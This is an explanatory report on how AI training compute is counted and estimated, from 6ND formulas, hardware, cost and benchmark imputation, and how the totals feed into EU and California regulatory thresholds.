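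The number format of a finished model is weak evidence of the format its developer trained it in. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations for a large open-weight model. Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training, which adapts a model to low precision, to prepare it for these formats, but could have done most of the pretraining in another format.

### Multiply-adds and factors of two

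Epoch AI and chip manufacturers count a fused multiply-add, a single instruction that multiplies and adds, as two operations. Counting it as one turns 6ND into 3ND. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, calls this difference in counting the most common reason that papers differ by a factor of two.

Counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two gives Llama 3.1 405B a total of 1.9e25 and would lower its index value from +0.26 to −0.04, just below GPT-4. The opposite mistake, doubling a figure that already counts both operations, would give 7.6e25.

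The mistake can be hard to spot from utilization. Counting each multiply-add in DeepSeek-V3's training as one operation and comparing the total with the 16-bit peak would give 17 percent, the same as the correct count gives against the 8-bit peak. A better test is to divide the published total by N × D. A result near 6 means the developer used the standard count, and one near 3 suggests it counted multiply-adds. A result near 8 may mean the total includes recomputation.

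### Open-weight models of 2026

The table lists 6ND for the main pretraining stage of several large models from 2026 and, for comparison, three older ones. The figures for Trinity Large come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and those for AliceAI from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Index, GPT-4 = 0 |
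|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8e25 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3e24 | −0.81 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1T | 32B | 15.5T | 3.0e24 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 33T | 9.7e24 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748B | 16B | 45T | 4.3e24 | −0.69 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 35B | 32B | 21.9T | 4.2e24 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 32T | 2.5e24 | −0.92 |
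| K2-Horizon 375B | 379B | 24B | 15.1T | 2.1e24 | −0.99 |
| Trinity Large | 400B | 13B | 17T | 1.3e24 | −1.20 |
| AliceAI 80B | 80B | about 3B | 17.5T | 3.2e23 | −1.82 |

All the 2026 models in the table used less training compute than GPT-4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but took about a quarter of the pretraining compute. Similarly, the 32B K2-Horizon model took about twice as many operations as the 375B one, because it is dense and its developers trained it on more tokens. AliceAI took almost the same number of operations as GPT-3, with under a fiftieth of the active parameters and 58 times the tokens. Its active parameter count is approximate, and rounding to the nearest billion could shift its index by up to 0.08.

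DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion active parameters to read a prompt and 16 billion to generate text. The table uses 16 billion because a model in training has to predict the next token at every position, which requires the whole network. Another 196 billion parameters are in lookup tables and add very little arithmetic. Putting all 748 billion parameters into the formula would give 2.0e26 FLOP, which is 47 times too high.

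Long sequences make some of these counts too low. After the main stage, the developers of K2-Horizon 375B trained it on another 1.9 trillion tokens, in sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. At that length, attention could take nearly eight times as many operations as calculations with the active parameters. Over all pretraining stages, including the later ones, attention could add about a third to 6ND, or 0.13 on the index. This upper limit assumes that each token attends to every earlier token in its sequence, even across unrelated documents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash avoids most of this growth by selecting a limited number of earlier entries for each token. Extending its context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the precision-weighted operations per generated token by only a quarter.

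Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is larger than any model in the table. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported the release of its weights in July. The model has 104 billion active parameters, so each trillion training tokens takes 6.2e23 FLOP. Pretraining on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would take 2.1e25 FLOP, the same as the estimate for GPT-4. Matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 61 trillion tokens.

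## Inferring undisclosed compute from hardware, cost and benchmark scores

The 6ND formula needs a parameter count and a token count, and the developers of most leading closed models publish neither. Outsiders have to estimate FLOP from other evidence, such as the size of a cluster, a remark about the budget or the model's test scores, and each of these estimates requires assumptions about what wasn't disclosed.

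### Chips and training time

If the hardware and the length of the run are public, the calculation is

C = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds.

Chips and time often come as a single number of chip-hours or chip-days. Epoch AI works through the case of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI wrote that training the version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI looked up the V100's 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, assumed 30 percent utilization and got

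2,500 × 86,400 × 125e12 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP.

OpenAI had not stated the number format, so Epoch AI guessed 16-bit because a large company was likely to use it in 2020, though models before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers. A guess about number format can affect the estimate more than a guess about utilization. MedBERT, a model for medical data, was trained on one V100 for a week, according to its developers, who did not report the precision. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of precision could change the compute total by a factor of 4.

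Epoch AI's usual range for utilization, 30 to 50 percent, extends only 0.11 orders of magnitude either side of its geometric midpoint, 39 percent. An analyst who knows the chips, the format and the duration can therefore get a good estimate without knowing the utilization. *The AI Brick Wall*, from the chip-industry research firm and newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts the practical ceiling for Nvidia's A100 at about 60 percent, even with every optimization available in 2022. If an estimate implies higher utilization on A100s, one of its inputs is probably wrong.

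Newer chips and number formats need their own utilization figures. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), another SemiAnalysis article, puts the best utilization on H100s at 40 percent in 16-bit formats and 35 percent in 8-bit ones, for runs with a trillion parameters. Since the 8-bit peak is twice as high, a developer who switches to 8-bit gets about 1.75 times as many operations from the same chip time. Not knowing the format therefore leaves an estimate of total compute uncertain by about 0.24 orders of magnitude.

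### GPT-4 from the leaked figures

The usual figures for GPT-4 are about 25,000 A100 chips, 90 to 100 days and 32 to 36 percent utilization. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. With the middle of each range, the steps are

25,000 × 312e12 = 7.8e18 FLOP/s at peak

95 × 86,400 = 8.2e6 seconds

7.8e18 × 8.2e6 × 0.34 = 2.2e25 FLOP.

The low ends of the two ranges give 1.9e25 and the high ends give 2.4e25. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 falls between them. The whole range covers only about 0.1 on the index, which is narrow for a run whose compute OpenAI has not disclosed.

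The figures come from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a SemiAnalysis article published four months after GPT-4's release. Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered the information "from many sources" but named none, and only paying subscribers could read the details. Most people know the figures from reposts such as *GPT-4 Tokens*, a page of online notes.

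Those notes also give a total of 2.15e25 FLOP. Dividing that by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives a utilization of 31.9 percent for a 100-day run and 35.4 percent for a 90-day run, almost exactly the reported range of 32 to 36 percent. Someone may well have calculated the utilization from the total, in which case using it to recompute the total provides no evidence for that total.

The 2024 article makes this more likely. Patel and Nishball repeated the total of 2.15e25 FLOP and the training time of 90 to 100 days, but gave the number of chips as about 20,000, a fifth fewer. A total calculated from the hardware should have fallen to about 1.7e25 FLOP. The published total stayed the same to three digits, which implies a utilization of 40 to 44 percent with the smaller number of chips.

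The total more likely came from the model's design. According to the leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which each token uses about 280 billion, and OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The operation count is then

6 × 280e9 × 13e12 = 2.18e25 FLOP,

which is within 2 percent of 2.15e25. It is tempting to treat the two calculations as independent estimates that confirm each other, but both sets of inputs came from the same leak. If the leak is wrong about the number of tokens, the "hardware" total is probably wrong too.

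The chip figures still provide a check if one replaces the reported utilization with Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50 percent. In that range, 25,000 A100s running for 95 days would perform 1.9e25 to 3.2e25 operations, and 20,000 would perform 1.5e25 to 2.6e25. Together, these estimates span −0.14 to +0.18 on the index. The chip figures also rule out large mistakes in the design figures. If the true token count were ten times higher, for example, the chips would have had to run at more than three times their peak speed. Both checks assume that the leaked chip counts and training time are roughly right, which no second source has established.

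Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, one accurate to within a factor of about 30. GPT-4 would have taken only about twice GPT-3's compute at the low end of that range, and more than Grok 4's at the high end. The definitions in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which displays Epoch AI's data, would put an estimate from a detailed leak in the Likely category, accurate to within a factor of 10. Even that range seems too wide for GPT-4, because the leaked figures would have to be badly wrong for the error to exceed a factor of 3.

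Analysts still use these numbers. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated for Epoch AI that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Any error in the leak would directly affect that result.

### Grok 3 and the largest runs since

The estimate for Grok 3 is better supported because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, talk publicly about their hardware. Epoch AI estimated 4.6e26 FLOP from their statements, the available chips and the training time, and labels the result high-precision.

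When Grok 3's pretraining ended, Musk wrote that it had taken "10X more compute than Grok 2", as Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0e25 FLOP, so the ratio gives 3.0e26 FLOP for Grok 3, which is 0.19 orders of magnitude below Epoch AI's own figure. The two figures don't contradict each other, because "10X" is a round number from a promotional post and covers only pretraining, and the Grok 2 figure is itself an estimate.

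The hardware formula is consistent with both totals. Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that xAI had used its Colossus cluster, which then had about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization in a 16-bit format, those chips would take 87 days to perform 3.0e26 operations and 133 days to perform 4.6e26. In an 8-bit format at 35 percent utilization, they would take 50 or 76 days. To choose between the totals, an analyst needs to know the format, how long the run lasted and how many chips it used at each stage.

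A ratio is convenient for a compute index because its logarithm is the distance between two models. Inflection AI, an American startup, announced that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which puts it at −0.40 on the index whatever GPT-4's total was. But Inflection, as an outsider, presumably had to rely on a guess or a rumor about GPT-4. Epoch AI multiplied its own GPT-4 estimate by 0.4 and got 8.4e24. It then raised the figure to 1.0e25, because Inflection said the older Inflection-2 had used that much and the new model beat it on a range of benchmarks.

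Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, based on its figures for Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Performing 5e26 operations in that much chip time would require an average of 5.6e14 FLOP/s per chip, which is 56 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak or 28 percent of its 8-bit peak. Reaching 56 percent would be unusually high for a large run, so the estimates of chip time and operations are easier to reconcile if xAI did at least part of the training in an 8-bit format. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that both estimates are quite uncertain.

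Grok 4 no longer has the highest estimate. On December 2, 2026, Our World in Data reported that Epoch AI's highest estimate was now about 9.4e26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. That is +1.65 on the index and 0.27 above Grok 4. The new estimate changes the recent growth rate only slightly. Between Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra, the highest estimate rose by 0.31 in 19 months, or about 0.2 a year, compared with a trend of 0.7 a year since 2020.

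OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google developed the seven models with the highest compute estimates. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI considers notable have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. These gaps make it hard for outsiders to check forecasts such as Epoch AI's projection, based on past trends, that about 30 notable models would be above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

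### Training cost

A developer that keeps its hardware secret may still mention what a model cost. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the hardware formula does the rest:

C = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.44e18 FLOP an hour. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. At $2, that is 7.2e17 FLOP per dollar, or 7.2e24 FLOP for $10 million.

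Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral AI, was trained with 1.1e25 FLOP, based on the reported training cost and the rates of the cloud provider Scaleway. That would be about 7.6 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent utilization. The estimate assumes that Mistral paid about what Scaleway charged and that the reported cost covered only the final training run. It also depends on the type of chip, the number format and the utilization. If Mistral had negotiated half the listed price, the same money would have bought 2.2e25 FLOP, which is slightly more than GPT-4's training compute instead of about half of it.

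The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rests on an even vaguer input, comments from Anthropic suggesting that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this to a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP and lists the model at 3.4e25, close to the geometric midpoint. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, 3.4e25 FLOP would cost $47 million, while $20 million would buy 1.4e25 FLOP. Anthropic also trains on chips from Google and Amazon, which have different speeds and prices, so a conversion at H100 rates is only a rough guide.

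Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute at 3.6e25 FLOP from benchmark scores and used Amodei's remark as a check. At the same rates, that much compute would cost $50 million, which is consistent with his remark but toward the high end. Amodei also said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in the training. This matters because a developer can train a model on the output of a larger one, and the smaller model's budget then omits some of the compute that contributed to its performance.

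The riskiest part of this method is deciding which cost a figure refers to. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated several costs for GPT-4 in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, and *GPT-4 Tokens* gives another, assuming $1 per A100-hour. The table shows the compute an analyst would infer by treating each figure as the rental cost of the final run, at that same price and 34 percent utilization.

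| What the figure covers | Cost | Implied compute (FLOP) | Index, GPT-4 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware depreciation and energy for the final run | $40 million | 1.5e25 | −0.14 |
| Cloud rental for the final run | $63 million | 2.4e25 | +0.06 |
| Hardware depreciation for the whole development | $90 million | 3.4e25 | +0.21 |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | 3.1e26 | +1.16 |

All four describe the same model, yet the last gives 20 times as much compute as the first. A headline about an "$800 million model" could easily refer to the cost of chips that the developer then used for years.

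Smaller confusions about what a cost figure covers are harder to notice. Cottier and colleagues found that costs calculated from cloud prices were, on average, about twice those calculated from depreciation and energy. If a developer that owns its chips reports the lower figure and an analyst divides it by a public cloud rate, the compute estimate will be about 0.3 orders of magnitude too low. The estimate for the final run will be too high if the reported cost includes experiments, failed attempts or staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, and that research staff, including their equity, account for 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost.

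The price of renting a chip is uncertain too. The $63 million estimate for GPT-4 is based on $1 per A100-hour, but *The AI Brick Wall* found that startups and other companies were paying about $1.50. At that rate, $63 million would buy 1.6e25 FLOP instead of 2.4e25.

The price that customers pay to use a model offers another way in. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov describes guessing the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models from the profit margin that their prices should leave. The next step is to assume a number of training tokens for each active parameter. If that ratio is r, then D = rN and

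C = 6N × rN = 6rN².

The original guess of 3e26 FLOP corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and a ratio of 120. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 1e26 FLOP, Nesov changed these to 450 billion and 60, which gives 7.3e25. This cut the estimate by a factor of 4, because halving the ratio halves the compute and the smaller N, which is squared in the formula, roughly halves it again. Nesov kept the prices consistent with the smaller model by assuming that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently when serving customers, so the prices fit both versions and can't be used to choose between them.

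### Imputation from benchmark scores

If a developer reveals neither hardware nor cost, researchers can still estimate a model's training compute by comparing its public benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method is called imputation. Epoch AI first collects scores on tests such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions), then fits a curve of score against training compute for each test.

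The curve is a sigmoid, an S shape. Scores start near the level of random guessing, climb as compute grows and flatten out near the maximum. If x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a common form is

S = a + (b − a) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where S is the score, a is the floor, b is the ceiling, m is the point halfway up and k sets the steepness. To estimate compute from a score, one solves for x:

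x = m + (1/k) × ln((S − a) ÷ (b − S)).

As an illustration, take a multiple-choice test with four options, so that guessing earns 25 percent and the ceiling is 100. Let the halfway point be at 1e25 FLOP and k be 0.64. A score of 70 percent then gives

x = 25 + ln(45 ÷ 30) ÷ 0.64 = 25.63,

or 4.3e25 FLOP. Epoch AI repeats the calculation for every benchmark with a score for the model and takes the median. If five tests gave 1.5e25, 2.2e25, 3.0e25, 4.3e25 and 9.0e25, the estimate would be 3.0e25. A model that does unusually well on one test, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on similar questions, therefore gains little from it.

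A small change in benchmark score can greatly change the compute estimate. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, Epoch AI found that scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute above 1e24 FLOP. The test has 198 questions, so seven more correct answers add 3.5 points and nearly double the estimate.

The problem is worse at the ends of the curve. In the middle of the illustrative sigmoid above, where the slope is 12 points per order of magnitude, three extra points raise the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8. Near the top, going from 95 to 98 percent raises it by a factor of about 31. Most models below 1e24 FLOP score no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, so their scores are almost useless for estimating compute. Imputation works only with tests that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model, so analysts need new ones as models improve.

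### Testing the method on known models

Epoch AI checked its imputations by leave-one-out cross-validation. It removed models with known compute from the data one at a time, each time fitting the curves to the remaining models and estimating the missing model's compute from its scores.

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. On the index, the average error is 0.34 and the upper end of the interval is 0.70. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2 was close, at 3.4e24 FLOP compared with a true value of 3.0e24. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was the worst of the listed cases, at 4.6e24 FLOP compared with a true value of 1.0e24.

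The estimate also depends on the choice of comparison models. When Epoch AI removed only Llama 3.1 405B, it estimated that model's training compute at 2.6e25 FLOP, well below the true 3.8e25. When it removed the whole Llama 3 family, the estimate rose to 4.6e25 because the curves had changed, even though the model's scores were the same.

An average error of a factor of 2.2 is small enough to distinguish GPT-3 from GPT-4, but not to distinguish most of the leading models of 2024 and early 2025 from one another. For example, Epoch AI's estimates of 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of 1.7. The scores cannot establish that GPT-4.5 took more compute unless the errors for the two models largely cancel out.

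The test probably makes the method look a little better than it is in practice. The known models had disclosed designs, and of those Epoch AI lists in its results, only Llama 3.1 405B used more than 1e25 FLOP. The method is mainly meant for estimating the compute of closed models above that level, where few known points constrain the curve and developers may have better methods than anyone has published.

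### Better methods look like more compute

Imputation assumes that the unknown model turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the known ones. If its developer has found a better training method, the model will score higher than others trained with the same compute, and the compute estimate will be too high. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model with an efficient design, was 4.6 times too high, which is consistent with this.

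Epoch AI reduces the problem by leaving inefficient models out of the fit. For its 2024 estimates, it used only models that scored at least as well for their compute as the Llama 3 family, reasoning that the closed models were probably at least that efficient. This raises the fitted score at a given level of compute, which lowers the compute estimates. The correction is only as good as this assumption about the closed models, whose efficiency is also undisclosed.

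The curve also goes out of date. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 all beat older models trained with the same amount of compute. It declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others in the analysis, and the result would probably have been too high. Nesov thinks methods introduced in 2026 improve a model about as much as tripling its compute. If so, a curve fitted to slightly older models would overestimate the compute of a model that uses them by a factor of about three, or 0.48 on the index.

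How fast the curve moves depends on the test. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) used scores on six benchmarks from about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. It fitted sigmoids to the top scores reached with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked whether curves fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. On four of the six tasks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, however, the top scores at a given amount of compute kept rising.

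Old curves may therefore still be usable for some kinds of test, but on math they will overestimate a recent model's training compute. Some curves show the best scores models achieve with a given amount of compute. Inverting one of these gives roughly the least compute that could explain a score, rather than a central estimate.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cause a separate difficulty, because they work through a problem at length before answering, and part of their performance comes from this computation after training. A developer can raise the score by letting the same model think for longer, without adding any training compute. A curve fitted to models that answer right away would attribute all of that improvement to training compute.

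Epoch AI gives no training compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It judges only that each is probably above 1e25 FLOP, because each is likely built on a model at least as good as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro and their developers have plenty of hardware. Fitting new curves to reasoning models alone would require known training compute for a good number of them, and would have to account for how long each one reasons. Imputation has become least reliable for the models people most want to place on the scale, since nearly all leading models are now reasoning models.

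### Why imputed values have to stay out of some studies

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4e25 FLOP by working out how much compute would explain its benchmark scores. If a researcher then uses that estimate to measure how much scores improve with ten times more compute, GPT-4.5 will be close to the fitted curve however much compute OpenAI really used. Adding more models whose compute was estimated this way would make the relationship look tighter and more certain without providing new evidence for it.

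The same circularity would spoil a study of efficiency. Suppose one company trains a model with 2e25 FLOP, while another needs 2e26 to reach the same scores. Imputing compute from scores would give both models the same figure, perhaps 6e25, which would hide the tenfold difference and make both developers' methods look average.

Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude imputed values from analyses of how benchmark scores relate to compute. On its mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP, benchmark scores were the basis for seven of the 25 compute figures, including those for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus. They also contributed to the estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2. Most of these values are easy to filter out because the database has a field for the estimation method, with labels such as "Reported", "Operation counting", "Hardware", "Cost" and "Benchmarks".

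Some imputed values are used in other estimates, though. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 relies on a comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose figure comes from benchmark scores, and on the possibility that Opus 4 is on a similar scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Researchers have to read the notes on each estimate as well as its label to find such cases.

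## What the total includes, and the legal thresholds that depend on it

Two developers could train identical models and honestly report compute totals that differ several-fold because they follow different rules about which operations to count. The choice of rule has had legal consequences since 2023, when governments began using training compute to decide which models to regulate.

### Which operations might count

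Every total should include pretraining. Developers sometimes start a new model from an older one's parameters and continue pretraining on more text. The new model's total should then include the operations used to train the older model, because the new model keeps what the older one learned.

In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, while learning from it takes about six. Suppose three of every four answers are discarded before the learning step. The model then generates four tokens for each one it learns from, so generation takes about eight operations per active parameter for every six spent on learning. A developer who reported only the learning would leave out more than half of this stage's compute.

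Many developers also train a separate reward model to score the answers. Epoch AI points out that this can involve generating millions of responses, and that compute rules generally don't account for it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, such as sample conversations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put its compute at about 1 percent of pretraining compute in most cases and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Adding 14 percent raises the index by only 0.06. It is less clear whose total should include the fine-tuning of an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 405B, because anyone can fine-tune it and publish the result. Epoch AI does not count such variants as separate models.

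Synthetic data is training text generated by another model. For Microsoft's Phi-4, generating it took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining, so counting it would raise the index by up to 0.10. Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. The text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and outsiders cannot calculate how many operations each token took because OpenAI hasn't published that model's size.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate the output of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. The compute used in the student's own training run is therefore a poor guide to what it can do. A fuller count would add the compute used to train the teacher and generate its output. Meta used its Llama 4 Behemoth model to teach the smaller Llama 4 models. Epoch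 AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2e25 FLOP, so under the fuller count even a tiny student of Behemoth would score at least +0.39. Adding up these totals across a company's models would count a shared teacher several times.

Failed runs and research experiments don't produce the final parameters, though the developer may have needed them to find a good design. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, which gives a rough idea of the amounts involved. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited breakdowns of how they use their chips. In its illustrative breakdown, 64 percent of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and development and 19 percent to serving customers.

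Westover and Sheffield (2026) draw an even broader boundary in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They want to slow AI progress by limiting all the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, so they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. That makes sense for a cap on a company, but it would be a strange way to compare two models, because a model's total would depend on how many of its developer's other ideas had failed.

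### One invented model, five totals

Take an invented model, M, whose developer has kept perfect records. The table adds one kind of operation at a time.

| Operations added | Amount (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Index, GPT-4 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.0e25 | 7.0e25 | +0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 2.1e25 | 9.1e25 | +0.64 |
| Synthetic data | 1.4e25 | 1.05e26 | +0.70 |
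| Training and running the teacher | 1.25e26 | 2.3e26 | +1.04 |
| Failed runs and experiments | 1.5e26 | 3.8e26 | +1.26 |

M's total is about 3 times GPT-4's compute under the narrowest rule and 18 times under the broadest. Epoch AI's database would list M at 9.1e25 FLOP, because it adds pretraining and post-training compute with equal weight and leaves out other uses, such as generating synthetic data. M passes 1e26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, only if the compute for its synthetic data is included.

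The compute totals for the reference run and the model need to include the same kinds of work. The estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 covers only the final run, so M's last score compares a whole research program with a single training run. If GPT-4's experiments and failed runs took as much compute as its final run, its broad total would be 4.2e25 FLOP, and M would score +0.96 instead of +1.26.

### Why one total is a weaker guide than it was

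When pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, leaving out post-training lowered a model's score by at most 0.05, and the total was a reasonable proxy for capability. Epoch AI argues, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, that this proxy has been growing less reliable. In 2025, post-training compute for reasoning models was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a post-training stage one tenth the size of pretraining would catch up in four to seven months. Its growth must then slow, because both stages use the same limited supply of chips.

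Epoch AI raises three issues with policies based on compute. One is that operations at different stages don't add equally to capability. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond at its high setting, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, or less than 0.04 on the index. Epoch AI also found that scores on that test rise about 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a gain of 29 points would have taken an increase of more than two orders of magnitude. But some of the improvement came from letting o1 think longer before it answered, so the comparison overstates the effect of the extra training.

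DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek tested the same model during its reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 training steps. That stage took a fifth as much compute as pretraining, adding 0.08 to the index.

Epoch AI also objects that the usual total omits the compute used for distillation, synthetic data and reward models. Including it would make the total more complete, but nobody knows how much each of these adds to capability per operation, or how they interact. For example, a reward model may improve a strong pretrained model much more than a weak one.

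Capability also depends on what happens after training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, makes a model much better at programming without any more training by giving it access to files and other software. OpenAI's o3 does much better on tests when it can use tools. A better counting rule would not solve this problem, because the same trained model can be more or less capable depending on the product around it.

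### Thresholds as a first filter

Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful for picking out the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler made the full case for this a year earlier. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins, but nobody can test the model's capabilities until it exists. Cloud companies can help verify the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a threshold mostly spares small developers.

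Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They therefore want to use the threshold to determine who must notify the government and test their models, and the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a worse error than including a harmless one above it, because the dangerous model would not have to be tested, while the harmless model's developer would only have to do some paperwork and testing.

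Heim and Koessler also recommend counting only pretraining compute. They argue that scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter, and that remeasuring compute after every modification is impractical. The argument about fine-tuning was reasonable in 2024 but no longer holds for models with extensive reinforcement learning. The practical objection is still reasonable, since outside developers constantly modify open-weight models. But Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training improvements can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, which would add 0.70 to 1.30 on the index.

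### The laws in December 2026

The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds, at 1e25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Providers can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will, and explain how they estimated the compute (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

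Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts compute from any activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the total for a distilled model also includes the original model's compute, Technology's Legal Edge explains. The same applies to a quantized model, one whose numbers the developer has converted to a smaller format. Epoch AI's complaint that rules leave out the teacher model's compute therefore doesn't apply to the EU. M's EU total would be around 2.3e26 FLOP rather than the 7.0e25 of its pretraining run, though both figures are far above 1e25.

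The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based approach to estimating compute, which corresponds to the chip-time formula, and an architecture-based approach, which corresponds to 6ND. Providers may use any method they judge accurate within 30 percent, which is −0.15 to +0.11 on the index. Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates, by comparison, may be off by a factor of 3. The Commission's two approaches can disagree by more than 30 percent if the developer recomputed all activations, which adds a third to the operations that 6ND counts. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, calls for standard methods and discusses the harder problem of detecting undeclared runs.

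A company that modifies someone else's model can become its provider under the law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure and it is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 1e25 FLOP, or about 3.3e24. Most fine-tuning uses far less than that, which largely resolves Heim and Koessler's concern about endless re-measurement.

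California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes it as the first set of US safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The legislature had passed an earlier bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

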